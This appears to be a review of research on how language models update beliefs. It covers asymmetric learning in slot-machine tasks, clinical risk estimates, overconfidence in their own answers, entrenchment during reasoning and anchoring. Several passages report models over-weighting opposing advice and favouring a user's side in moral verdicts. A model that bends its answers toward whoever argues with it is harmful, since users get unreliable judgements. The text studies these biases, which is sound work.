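Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted this model to the choices of Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. In each of 50 runs, Claude made 96 visits to four casinos, each with two machines. Each machine had either a 25% or a 75% chance of paying 50 cents, and otherwise paid nothing. The prompt listed all the earlier choices and payouts. The best-fitting learning rates were 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected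 ones.

With these learning rates, a machine's estimated value rises quickly and falls slowly. If it starts at 0.25 dollars, one win raises it to 0.25 + 0.87 × (0.50 − 0.25), or about 0.47. A loss then lowers it only to 0.47 − 0.10 × 0.47, or about 0.42. A Bayesian who initially treated every payout rate as equally likely would be back at 0.25 after the same win and loss.

The error persists over many plays. A machine that pays a quarter of the time is worth 12.5 cents a play, but with these two rates the player's estimate would settle at about 37 cents on average. An untried machine starts at 25 cents, so the player could stay with the bad machine and never discover that the one beside it pays three times as often.

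In another experiment, the prompt also included what the unchosen machine would have paid. Claude again seemed to learn more from good outcomes for the machine it chose, but more from bad outcomes for the machine it didn't choose. Claude gave more weight to whatever made its choice look right, so "optimism" is a poor name for the pattern. A model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming outcomes fitted the choices better than a model with four separate rates.

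The researchers then mixed Claude's own choices with visits on which "someone else" had played. The fitted rates for Claude's own choices were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones, while a single rate was enough to fit the other player's results. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry depends on agency, that is, on the prompt presenting the choice as the model's own. The drop from 0.87 to 0.35 also suggests that the fitted rates depend heavily on the game.

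### Whether the fitted rates show a bias

Schubert and colleagues doubt that the asymmetry is a mistake. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to win as much as possible in the same kinds of games. These agents outperformed both Claude and human players. When they fitted the learning model to the agents' choices, Schubert and colleagues found the same asymmetry for chosen machines, the same reversal for unchosen ones, and no asymmetry without agency. They therefore regard asymmetric updating as rational in these tasks, and leave open whether language models also do it where it costs them money.

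Another possibility is that the trained agents do not update asymmetrically at all. Training of this kind tends to produce agents that behave roughly like Bayesian learners, and a Bayesian learner can look biased when researchers fit fixed learning rates to its choices. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, demonstrated this with simulated players. A Bayesian player estimates a machine's chance of paying as it would a coin's chance of heads: (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k wins in n plays. Rewriting the next update in the Rescorla–Wagner form gives:

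learning rate = 1/(n + 3)

The Bayesian learner's learning rate is the same for wins and losses, and it falls with experience, from 1/3 for the first play to 1/13 after ten. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) proves a matching result for a game with two machines, in which the Bayesian learner and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with a suitably adapting rate make identical decisions whenever they have seen the same history.

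Even so, when Godara fitted a model with four fixed learning rates to the choices of simulated Bayesians, the fitted rates showed the familiar bias towards confirming outcomes. The model had separate rates for good and bad surprises from the chosen and the unchosen machine. A Bayesian switches machines less with experience, because each new outcome hardly moves its estimates, while a player with equal, fixed rates keeps reacting to the latest result. A fixed-rate model can reproduce the Bayesian's steadier choices by learning more from confirming outcomes, since this pushes the values of the two machines apart. The bias in the fitted rates therefore comes from the Bayesians' accumulated experience, even though they do not favour confirming outcomes.

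Godara also fitted the competing models to published data from an earlier experiment on people. The Bayesian model had the best average score after a penalty for extra parameters, but the confirmation-bias model fitted the raw choices better. The paper proposes an experiment that could distinguish the two models, and the same test would work on a language model. A Bayesian player who has favoured a machine that pays half the time will estimate its payout rate at close to 50%, while a player with a confirmation bias may put it at, say, 80%. If the experimenter then introduces a third machine and lets the player learn that it pays 65% of the time, the Bayesian should choose it and the biased player should refuse it.

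Claude's fitted rate of 0.87 looks too high for a good Bayesian, whose rate never exceeds 1/3. Another possible explanation for a high rate is that models follow the latest result. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash made 100 choices per game and saw both options' payoffs each time. On average, 78% to 91% of their choices matched the rule "take whichever option paid more last time", compared with 67% for people. But that rule responds as strongly to losses as to wins, so it could not explain Claude's low rate of 0.10 for losses.

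Newer models have reacted very little to losses. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) ran 200 games of 100 choices per condition with DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. When both options paid 25% of the time and the sampling was least random, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of games, a model chose one option at least 80 times out of 100. These figures are counts of actual choices, so they don't depend on any learning model.

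They do not establish asymmetric updating, though. Wang and colleagues fitted a single learning rate for wins and losses, between 0.09 and 0.22 in this condition, and an inverse temperature of 5, the maximum their method allowed. That fit seems to predict too much switching. If a win counts as 1, the favoured option has an average value of about 0.25, and the other option's value cannot fall below zero. A player with an inverse temperature of 5 would then switch on roughly 22% of turns, not 3%.

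The single-rate model is missing something, which could be a lower learning rate for losses, a learning rate that declines with experience, or a habit of repeating the last choice. Godara notes that such a habit can also produce apparent asymmetry. The slot-machine experiments are good evidence that models persist with their choices, but much weaker evidence that their beliefs respond unevenly to good and bad outcomes.

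### Intensive-care patients

A more direct method is to ask a model for a probability before and after the news. Zeng and Zhang (2026) did this with intensive-care records in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* and found a pessimistic asymmetry. The records covered 2,000 patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At up to four points in the first 24 hours after admission, a model estimated the patient's risk of needing invasive ventilation within the next day.

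The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for asymmetry with its visible reasoning switched off. They took 4,545 transitions from one time point to the next, held the patient's earlier condition and the model's earlier assessment fixed, and invented new readings that were better or worse. The strongest versions changed breathing rate by 14 breaths a minute, blood oxygen saturation by 7 percentage points and oxygen supply by 4 litres a minute.

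| Strength of evidence | Rise in risk after worsening | Fall in risk after improvement | Difference | Difference corrected for headroom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subtle | 16.43 points | 11.66 points | 4.78 points | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.86 points | 18.72 points | 12.14 points | 0.061 |
| Strong | 45.21 points | 25.55 points | 19.65 points | 0.158 |

The model's updates depended on the content of the prompt. Its estimate stayed the same when the prompt reported no new measurements, and moved by an average of only 0.74 points when the prompt repeated the old ones. Stronger evidence produced larger changes in both directions.

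The last column corrects for the limited room a probability has to move. A risk of 30% can rise by 70 points but fall by only 30. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each rise by the room above the earlier estimate and each fall by the room below it, then subtracted the share for falls from the share for rises. After this correction, subtle evidence moved the model slightly more when it was good, while moderate and strong evidence still moved it more when it was bad.

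The headroom correction differs from a Bayesian benchmark because it can give a perfect reasoner a nonzero score. Suppose the starting risk is 30% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 in either direction. Bayes' rule raises the risk to 79% or lowers it to 4.5%. The rise uses 71% of the available room and the fall uses 85%, so a perfect reasoner would score about −0.14. At a starting risk of 70%, the same reasoner would score +0.14.

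The researchers also split the results for strong evidence into four groups by earlier risk. The corrected asymmetry was 0.324 in the lowest-risk group and between 0.036 and 0.067 in the other three. For patients at high risk, Bayes' rule alone could produce positive scores that small. It would not explain the positive score in the lowest-risk group, where a perfect reasoner facing equal evidence should get a negative score.

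The good and bad readings were not necessarily equally informative, even though they were planned to differ from the starting point by the same amounts, within physiological limits. If a patient's oxygen saturation is 97%, a 7-point fall to 90% is worrying, but it can rise by only 3 points, and a reading of 100% gives a doctor very little new information. Patients at low risk probably had the most normal readings, and so the least room for a meaningful improvement. Without the true likelihood ratios, we can't tell how much of the 19.65-point difference is an error, or whether a symmetric response would have been correct.

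### Carrying an old assessment forward

A model that raises its estimates faster than it lowers them could cause trouble when it monitors a patient for hours. Zeng and Zhang compared estimates based on the current records alone with estimates based on those records and the model's own previous assessment. Including the previous assessment raised Qwen3-8B's estimates by 9.5 points on average. It made the prediction worse in 46% of cases, better in 30%, and no different in the rest, and it increased the average error by 3.62 points.

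The upward drift fits the asymmetry, since one overshoot can feed into the next estimate. The drift may also explain much of the harm, because at most half of the cases led to ventilation within a day, so raising every estimate would worsen more predictions than it improved. The model was also weak at the task to begin with. Given one case that led to ventilation and one that did not, it would have ranked them correctly only 54.5% of the time.

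This harm appeared in all eight open models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 points, and larger versions did not always do better. The pattern also appeared when Qwen3-8B predicted which patients would need drugs to support their blood pressure. However, the test of good and bad readings covered only Qwen3-8B and only breathing, so it leaves open whether larger models, or the same model with reasoning switched on, would show the asymmetry.

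In another experiment, the researchers kept the current records fixed and replaced the previous risk estimate with an invented figure. Raising that figure from 10% to 90% increased the new estimate by 26.2 points. In the blood-pressure task, the effect was 24.5 points.

The earlier figure should have had little effect on the new estimate, because it came with no reasons attached and the current records summarised the preceding 24 hours, which covered the whole stay at every time point. The model might still have reasonably assumed that the figure reflected something the summary left out. A large effect would have been right if the figure had been a genuine prior, based on information missing from the current records. With no new evidence at all, the new estimate should have shifted with it by the full 80 points.

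Two changes to the prompt reduced the influence of Qwen3-8B's previous estimate, but neither significantly improved accuracy. Asking the model to assess the current evidence first reduced that influence by 1.41 points. Telling it that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date reduced the influence by 1.31 points but increased the average error by 0.39 points.

Zeng and Zhang had more success with a filter outside the model. It starts with two estimates, one made with the previous assessment and one without. Seven measurements, such as oxygen saturation and blood acidity, each count as a vote for improvement, deterioration or no real change. The filter keeps the estimate made with the previous assessment only if the votes point clearly in the same direction as the difference between the two estimates. Otherwise, it uses the estimate made from current records.

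Without the filter, 60.4% of the revisions that affected accuracy made it worse. When the filter required a net majority of two votes, the share fell to 46.9%. Random selections of the same number of revisions averaged 60.4%, so the filter was selecting better revisions. However, it let the previous assessment influence only 5.63% of predictions, and those were no more accurate on average than estimates made without the previous assessment. Nearly all the practical benefit came from ignoring that assessment.

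### Contrary evidence and moral judgements

Models also weigh evidence differently depending on whether it agrees with their current view in tasks other than slot machines, but which kind they favor varies. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models decided whether to convict after successive rounds of evidence. They discounted weak evidence that contradicted stronger evidence from earlier rounds, and still departed from Bayes' rule when prompted to follow it. Because the contrary evidence came later, its timing could explain part of the effect. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to advice opposing their answer.

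Both patterns can seem to appear at once when a question has more than two answers. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models to answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. The prompt then restated the model's answer and gave an argument for a position on the other side of the scale. In every model, the probability of the original answer fell by more than the probability of the advocated answer rose. When the two answers were at least four points apart, the advocated answer gained almost no probability.

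Compromise could explain why the models seem quick to doubt their own answers and slow to accept alternatives. If a model moves 40 percentage points of probability from position 2 to position 3 after an argument for position 6, it lowers the probability of its original answer without raising that of position 6. The average position on the scale is a fairer measure, and it moved towards the position argued for in all eight models. The models closed 30% to 50% of the gap when that position was up to two points away, but only 7% to 24% when it was at least four points away.

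Bayes' rule can also produce this decline with distance. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 20% to a nearby position and 0.1% to a distant one. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the nearby position to 71%, but the distant one only to 1%. The decline could therefore reflect how confident the models were at the start. The decline was hardly visible on a small set of 17 factual questions, where three of the four models tested showed no significant effect of distance.

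Models also respond unevenly to what people say about their own behaviour. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, added short remarks to 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They then asked four models for new verdicts. Self-critical remarks shifted verdicts towards blaming the narrator. Self-defending remarks, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", also did so, raising the share of verdicts that put the narrator alone at fault by 1.9 percentage points.

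It makes sense to give more weight to an admission than to a denial, because people have a motive to defend themselves. A model can even coherently assign more blame after either one, as long as it assigns less when the narrator says neither. Some edits also did more than add a remark. In one post, the claim of innocence replaced the narrator's closing question about whether they had been wrong, which removed a sign of doubt. The added remarks changed 10.8% of verdicts, which is within the range of the models' ordinary inconsistency, since they disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of unchanged posts.

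Samanta and colleagues used posts from the same forum and found no significant effect of a self-critical or defensive tone on the final verdict. But when a simulated user told the story in conversation, models gave a lower probability that the user was at fault than when they read the same facts passively. This made their verdicts more accurate when the forum had sided with the user and less accurate when it had not, so for most models the overall error hardly changed. Models favoured the user most strongly early in the conversation. Larger models did so less as more incriminating details emerged, while smaller models tended to keep favouring the user.

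## Sticking to an answer already given

A model that keeps its answer after an objection may be right to do so. If it gives option B a probability of 95%, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time answers A, Bayes' rule lowers the probability only to 89%. A strong prior with good grounds behind it should survive weak evidence. From the outside, two biases can look the same:

- Choice-supportive bias is extra confidence in an answer because the model can see that it gave it.
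- Belief entrenchment is a predictable tendency to move further towards the side one already leans to.

Researchers can distinguish a justified prior from choice-supportive bias by hiding the model's earlier answer. The bias should disappear, but the prior should stay the same because it comes from the model's knowledge about the question. Belief entrenchment can only be detected over many questions, because any single move towards the favoured side could be a sound response to good evidence.

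### Hiding the first answer

Researchers can delete a language model's earlier answer from its context, whereas people cannot forget a choice on request. Kumaran and colleagues used this in an experiment where a model answered questions about city latitudes and then received advice from a fictional adviser. In the first turn, they recorded the model's token probabilities, rescaled to fit its actual accuracy. In the second turn, the prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The adviser's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten, and its answer agreed with the model's, disagreed with it or was replaced with "xx". The researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations. The figures here are from the 2025 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

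Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When given opposing advice, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, a figure inferred from the averages. This last difference is fairly harmless, since a model that can see its first answer has no reason to pick again at random.

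When Gemma received no advice and could not see its first answer, its average confidence stayed within 0.1 points of its first-turn level. Showing the answer raised its confidence by 21 points, although the prompt contained no new information about the city. Gemma's accuracy of about 75% cannot justify so large a rise.

To test whether Gemma was just copying its earlier answer, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always gets right. In some runs they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own, so it was still processing the question. In another control, the prompt listed the latitudes of 400 invented cities, so the model did not have to rely on memory. The bias was about as large as before, which suggests that it is not caused by context overriding knowledge stored in the weights.

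The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. An ideal reasoner would generally give more weight to a similar model's answer than to its own, because its own answer adds little new evidence. The prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, so the change of author may not explain the whole result.

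### The same answer under two names

Chat models receive each part of a conversation marked as either the user's turn or the model's own, so a cleaner test is to move the same answer from one to the other. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed each option of a four-option question in one turn or the other and asked how likely that option was to be correct. They call the difference in estimated likelihood between the two placements ownership bias.

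| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence in "own" answers, average of six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Verbal label, converted to a number | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

A model that mainly deferred to users would have shown the opposite. But the experiment was a weak test of deference, because the user's version presented the answer as part of a quiz question without saying that the user believed it.

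Some extra confidence in one's own answer is reasonable. A model that gets 75% of four-option questions right should trust an option it picked more than an arbitrary one. But this experiment presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so three of them were answers it would not have picked. The models may have reasonably trusted these answers because the transcript falsely showed that they had chosen them. Two other results count against this explanation. On school maths problems, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a confidence gap of 10 to 20 points for answers the models had generated themselves, and the extra confidence made their calibration worse. The models' confidence in the four options, which should total 100%, also totalled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as their own, compared with 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

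Models also give more weight to text attributed to them when it opposes their current answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read a counterargument to an answer and, on average, changed the answer 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt said they had written the counterargument in an earlier session than when it was anonymous. This result fits a general tendency to trust text attributed to the model better than a tendency to defend a position.

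Ownership seems to matter less when the model can check the point by rereading, as it can with a text's capitalization but not with a question about latitude. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as writing in capital letters, and offered a correction that a program had verified. The models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the corrections, and models from other families rejected 20.4%. With only 85 drafts, the difference could be chance, and the study could not rule out an effect smaller than about 13 points. The outside models also differed a lot in strictness.

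### Too much weight on opposing advice

When Kumaran and colleagues hid the first answer, they found a second error in the opposite direction. Opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as an ideal Bayesian observer's, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

| Model | Changed a hidden answer after opposing advice | Changed a visible answer after opposing advice | Response ratio, opposing advice | Response ratio, agreeing advice |
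| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

The response ratios are for hidden answers. They exclude o1-preview because OpenAI did not give access to its token probabilities. All four models are now old, and only o1-preview was trained to reason at length before answering.

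The most convincing sign of over-reaction comes from tests with an adviser who is right 50% of the time, which is chance level on a two-option question. Gemma 3 12B still switched more often than not when its first-turn confidence was below 77%. This threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70% accuracy. An ideal observer would switch only if the adviser's accuracy were higher than its own confidence, so its thresholds would be 50%, 60% and 70%.

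GPT-4o's ratios need more caution because its confidence fell about 15 points below the ideal when the prompt hid its answer and gave no advice. Something in the wording made it less sure, perhaps the odd statement that "xx" had replaced its answer. The calculation counts that drop as part of the response to advice, which raises the ratio for opposing advice and lowers it for agreeing advice. Gemma 3 12B showed no such drop.

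### How one model can be stubborn and easily swayed

The two errors can coexist because they enter the update at different points. *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, a study of people, treats them as separate mechanisms. One adds a fixed amount of confidence to the chosen option, whatever the later evidence. The other gives different weights to confirming and disconfirming evidence. Putting both into one equation gives:

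final log-odds = prior log-odds + b + w × log likelihood ratio

Here b is the boost from a visible answer and is zero when the answer is hidden. The weight w is above 1 for opposing advice.

Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, so the correct posterior is 56%. Let the boost from seeing its own answer, b, be 2.1, which would raise 75% to 96% without any advice, and let the weight on the advice, w, be 2.5. If the model can't see its answer, its confidence falls to about 27% and it switches. If it can, the boost and the over-reaction to the advice cancel, and its confidence ends back at 75%. Someone who saw only the second case would think the model had ignored the adviser.

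The measured averages show a similar cancellation. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 27B's confidence was 34 points below the ideal when it could not see its earlier answer, and within one point of the ideal when it could. In GPT-4o, the boost from seeing its answer was too weak to offset opposing advice. It changed 0.7% of its visible answers when it received no advice and 83.8% after opposing advice.

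Kumaran and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to Gemma 3 12B's answers on four-option factual questions, and it also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school maths questions well. Showing Gemma its earlier answer added 1.35 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 3.9. A Bayesian answering a two-option question would raise the odds by about as much if an independent adviser with 79% accuracy agreed.

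They also found that models were less likely to switch answers when their initial confidence was higher. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) reports nearly the opposite in conversations with users, where models defended low-confidence answers and gave up high-confidence ones. The difference might come partly from how confidence was measured. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models rate their confidence in an answer and later decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while token probabilities usually predicted both about equally well. A stated prior may therefore already include some willingness to stand by the answer, which makes it a poor input for Bayes' rule. But this doesn't resolve the conflict between the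 two findings, because it implies that models should keep answers with high stated confidence.

### Would a better ideal observer change the result?

The ideal observer treats the two models' errors as independent, which is doubtful for an adviser trained on the same dataset. The table below applies Gemma 3 12B's average ratios to a model that starts at 75% and an adviser with 70% accuracy. The model falls about 48 points after opposing advice and rises about 14 after agreeing advice. The table compares these changes with the correct ones for different amounts of shared error.

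| Share of the model's mistakes the adviser repeats | Correct shift, opposing | Correct shift, agreeing | Response ratio, opposing | Response ratio, agreeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% (independent errors) | −18.75 points | +12.5 points | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 60% | −15 points | +5 points | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 80% | −8.3 points | +1.5 points | 5.8 | 9.3 |

When the adviser shares some of the model's errors, both kinds of advice are less informative, so the model over-reacts to opposing advice even more. The finding that the model handles agreeing advice almost correctly no longer holds. If the adviser repeats 60% of the model's mistakes, the model overweights both kinds of advice by nearly the same ratio. If the adviser repeats 80%, the model overweights agreeing advice more than opposing advice.

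Measuring changes in percentage points also affects the comparison. A model that is 75% confident can rise by at most twice the ideal amount after this adviser agrees, but it can fall by up to four times the ideal amount after the adviser disagrees. If it gave all advice 2.5 times its proper weight in log-odds, its confidence would move by 2.6 times the ideal amount after disagreement and 1.7 times after agreement. So there is strong evidence that these models over-react to opposing advice, but the evidence that they treat agreement differently depends on what they should have assumed about the adviser.

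### The Martingale Score

Visible answers are only one way for a model to become stuck. It can also talk itself further into a view while reasoning, and He and colleagues designed the Martingale Score to detect this. They had six models reason step by step about three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A second model, usually GPT-4o, acted as judge. It received the list of steps and filled in a probability for the start and after each step. Each probability serves as the prior for the one that follows. Over many questions, the researchers then fit the line:

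update = M × prior + constant + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. A step-by-step argument adds no outside information, so a perfect reasoner would not change its belief. A limited reasoner can learn something by working through a problem, but the martingale property still applies. If M is 0.1, two beliefs that start at 80% and 30% move apart by an average of 5 percentage points per step.

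The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and system prompt. The researchers also tried debate, in which two copies of a model argued opposite sides. These are the averages of the scores they report:

| Task | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting | 0.037 | −0.010 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 0.072 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.057 | 0.143 |

He and colleagues report 0.086 for step-by-step reasoning on paper acceptance, which matches their individual scores only if the minus signs are dropped. They also conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but on paper acceptance average entrenchment was higher with debate. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason, had the least entrenchment, and the other five were similar to each other. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made little difference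 to average entrenchment, which was 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it.

Forecasts were less accurate where entrenchment was greater. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Step-by-step forecasts were slightly better than that where the Martingale Score was near zero, and worse where it was about 0.04. The link held after controls for model, prompt and reasoning method. The lower accuracy helps rule out the possibility that the priors were too cautious and reasoning rightly made them firmer, since that should have improved the forecasts. He and colleagues did not establish a link for forecasts of paper acceptance, which they attributed to noise in the conference's decisions.

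### Errors in the elicited prior

The judge's instructions make it less clear whose beliefs the score measures. The judge, GPT-4o, has to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", so the starting probability is its own opinion of the question and the later ones show how far the reasoning persuaded it. If the tested model starts with the opposite view, reasoning that entrenches that view will look like a change of mind. This might explain why three models got negative scores on paper acceptance when the prompt told them to argue only for their existing belief, which should have produced the most entrenchment.

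Random noise in the prior lowers the score. If the judge writes 70% where its settled view is 60%, and the next probability is an accurate 60%, the data show a fall of 10 points that never happened. Priors that are too high by chance precede false falls, and priors that are too low precede false rises. For an ideal updater, whose true slope is zero, the expected score is:

M = −(noise variance) / (variance of true priors + noise variance)

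If true priors vary by 30 points (one standard deviation) and the noise is 10 points, M is −0.10. A noisy prior could therefore hide entrenchment as large as the average on ChangeMyView. This makes the near-zero scores for debate on forecasting weak evidence that debate removes entrenchment.

This formula assumes that the noise is independent at each step. GPT-4o's probabilities had correlations of only 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other judge models. If all the disagreement were independent noise, an ideal updater would score around −0.23, whereas nearly all the real scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Most of the disagreement is probably stable, with one judge consistently giving higher probabilities than another on the same question, and a stable error cancels out of the update.

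Noise of this kind can't create a positive score, but hindsight can. The judge receives the whole chain before it fills in any probability, so its "prior" may already lean towards the conclusion. If the recorded prior contains a fraction h of the coming update, an ideal updater's expected score is:

M = h(1 − h)V / (P + h²V)

V is the variance of the true updates, and P is the variance of the true priors. If a tenth of each update leaks into the prior and V is half of P, then M is 0.045, which is above the average for step-by-step forecasting. Researchers could remove this leak by asking for each probability before the judge sees the next step.

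## Anchoring on irrelevant numbers

Anchoring occurs when an uninformative number pulls a later estimate towards it. Suppose a prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks what a pelican weighs. The machine was just as likely to stop on 114 whatever pelicans weigh, so any consistent shift in the model's estimates towards 114 is an over-reaction.

People also use "anchoring" to describe relying on a number that does carry information, such as a seller's asking price, even though an estimate should move somewhat toward such a number. Others use it for an order effect, in which whichever real evidence came first, such as the first few worked examples in a prompt, gets too much weight.

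### The two-step question and the anchoring index

The standard test comes from a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A wheel stopped at 10 or 65, and participants judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

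The anchoring index puts such results on a common scale:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

If the anchors are 100 and 500 and the estimates are 220 and 340, the index is 120/400, or 0.3. An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. For the people in the 1974 experiment, the index was 20/55, or 0.36.

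An index of 0.3 could mean that a model takes a weighted average, with 30% of the weight on the anchor and 70% on its own estimate (about 271 in this example). It could also mean that the model repeats the anchor in 30% of its answers and ignores it in the rest. Average estimates cannot distinguish these two cases. Medians are better for this, because a minority of copied answers hardly changes the median if the other answers are close together.

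### Eleven models and 100 synthetic questions

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested eleven models on questions that DeepSeek-R1 had drafted and people had checked. (DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the models tested.) Sixty questions used the two-step format, for example asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2500 fjords and then how many it has. The other 40 put an irrelevant statement, such as the one about the slot machine, before a single question. These are the results for five of the models:

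| Model | Average index, two-step | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-statement questions anchored | All questions anchored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

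Across all eleven models, the share of anchored questions ran from 22% to 61%, but the criteria are loose. A two-step question counted as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. The researchers dropped the minus sign from negative indices, so a large move away from the anchors also counted. For the irrelevant statements, they required a statistically significant difference and an average change of more than 20%, in either direction, from the answer without the statement. A model whose answers vary that much between samples would meet the 20% threshold with no anchor at all. This probably inflates the figures for the smallest models.

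The strongest models' answers barely changed in response to irrelevant statements but still shifted on about a third of the two-step questions. The two columns use different criteria, so the comparison is rough. The gap is also to be expected, because a slot machine obviously has no connection with pelicans, whereas nothing in the fjord question shows that 2500 is arbitrary, and people who ask such questions often pick a number near the truth.

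### Remedies, and why reasoning might help

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two small models. The figures are the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Instruction to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Relevant background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second attempt at the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
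| Fine-tuning on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Two-stage reasoning | 24.7% | 40.8% |

In two-stage reasoning, the model sets out a standard for its answer and then rethinks the question. This cut anchoring on two-step questions from 38% to 19% in Llama and from 43% to 34% in Qwen. With irrelevant statements, the share rose in both models, reaching 50% in Qwen. Since that measure also includes random variation, the share may have risen only because longer answers varied more.

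The researchers argue that reasoning helps because it adds other information to the context, which dilutes the anchor. They found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the model was not anchored. But the causation could also run the other way, because a model with little relevant knowledge has little besides the anchor to write about. The comparison between models isn't decisive either, since GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, did almost as well as DeepSeek-R1. Still, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also observed less anchoring in reasoning models in simulated price negotiations.

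### Questions the models have not memorised

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment is so famous that a model may have learned from its training data which answer goes with which anchor. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore used the original question only as a check and left it out of the main results. The replacement questions were about other groups of countries in the United Nations, such as Asian or French-speaking ones. One set kept the anchors 10 and 65, and another used new pairs that were also 55 points apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90.

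Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each of six small, older models gave to every answer from "0%" to "100%", rather than sampling answers, and used these probabilities to compute each model's average answer. Higher anchors raised this average in most cases, with new pairs of anchors as well as the original pair, so memory of the 1974 experiment is unlikely to explain the effect. With the original anchors, the median model's estimate rose by 7.2 points, an anchoring index of 0.13. A model would have the same index if it put 13% of its probability on repeating the anchor and otherwise ignored it.

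The study also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability, by comparing that probability with and without the anchor for every combination of the other parts of the prompt. This contribution did not always rise when the estimate did, and in GPT-Neo 125M the two often moved in opposite directions. This can happen because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 answers. An anchor that makes high answers more probable and low ones less probable can shift the estimate a lot while leaving that average unchanged.

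### Where the anchor acts in the network

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to study Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions where it had been anchored. They ran the original prompt, then a corrupted version, then the corrupted version again with the network's internal activity from the original run restored at one layer and one word. If this brought back the original output, that spot carried information the output depended on.

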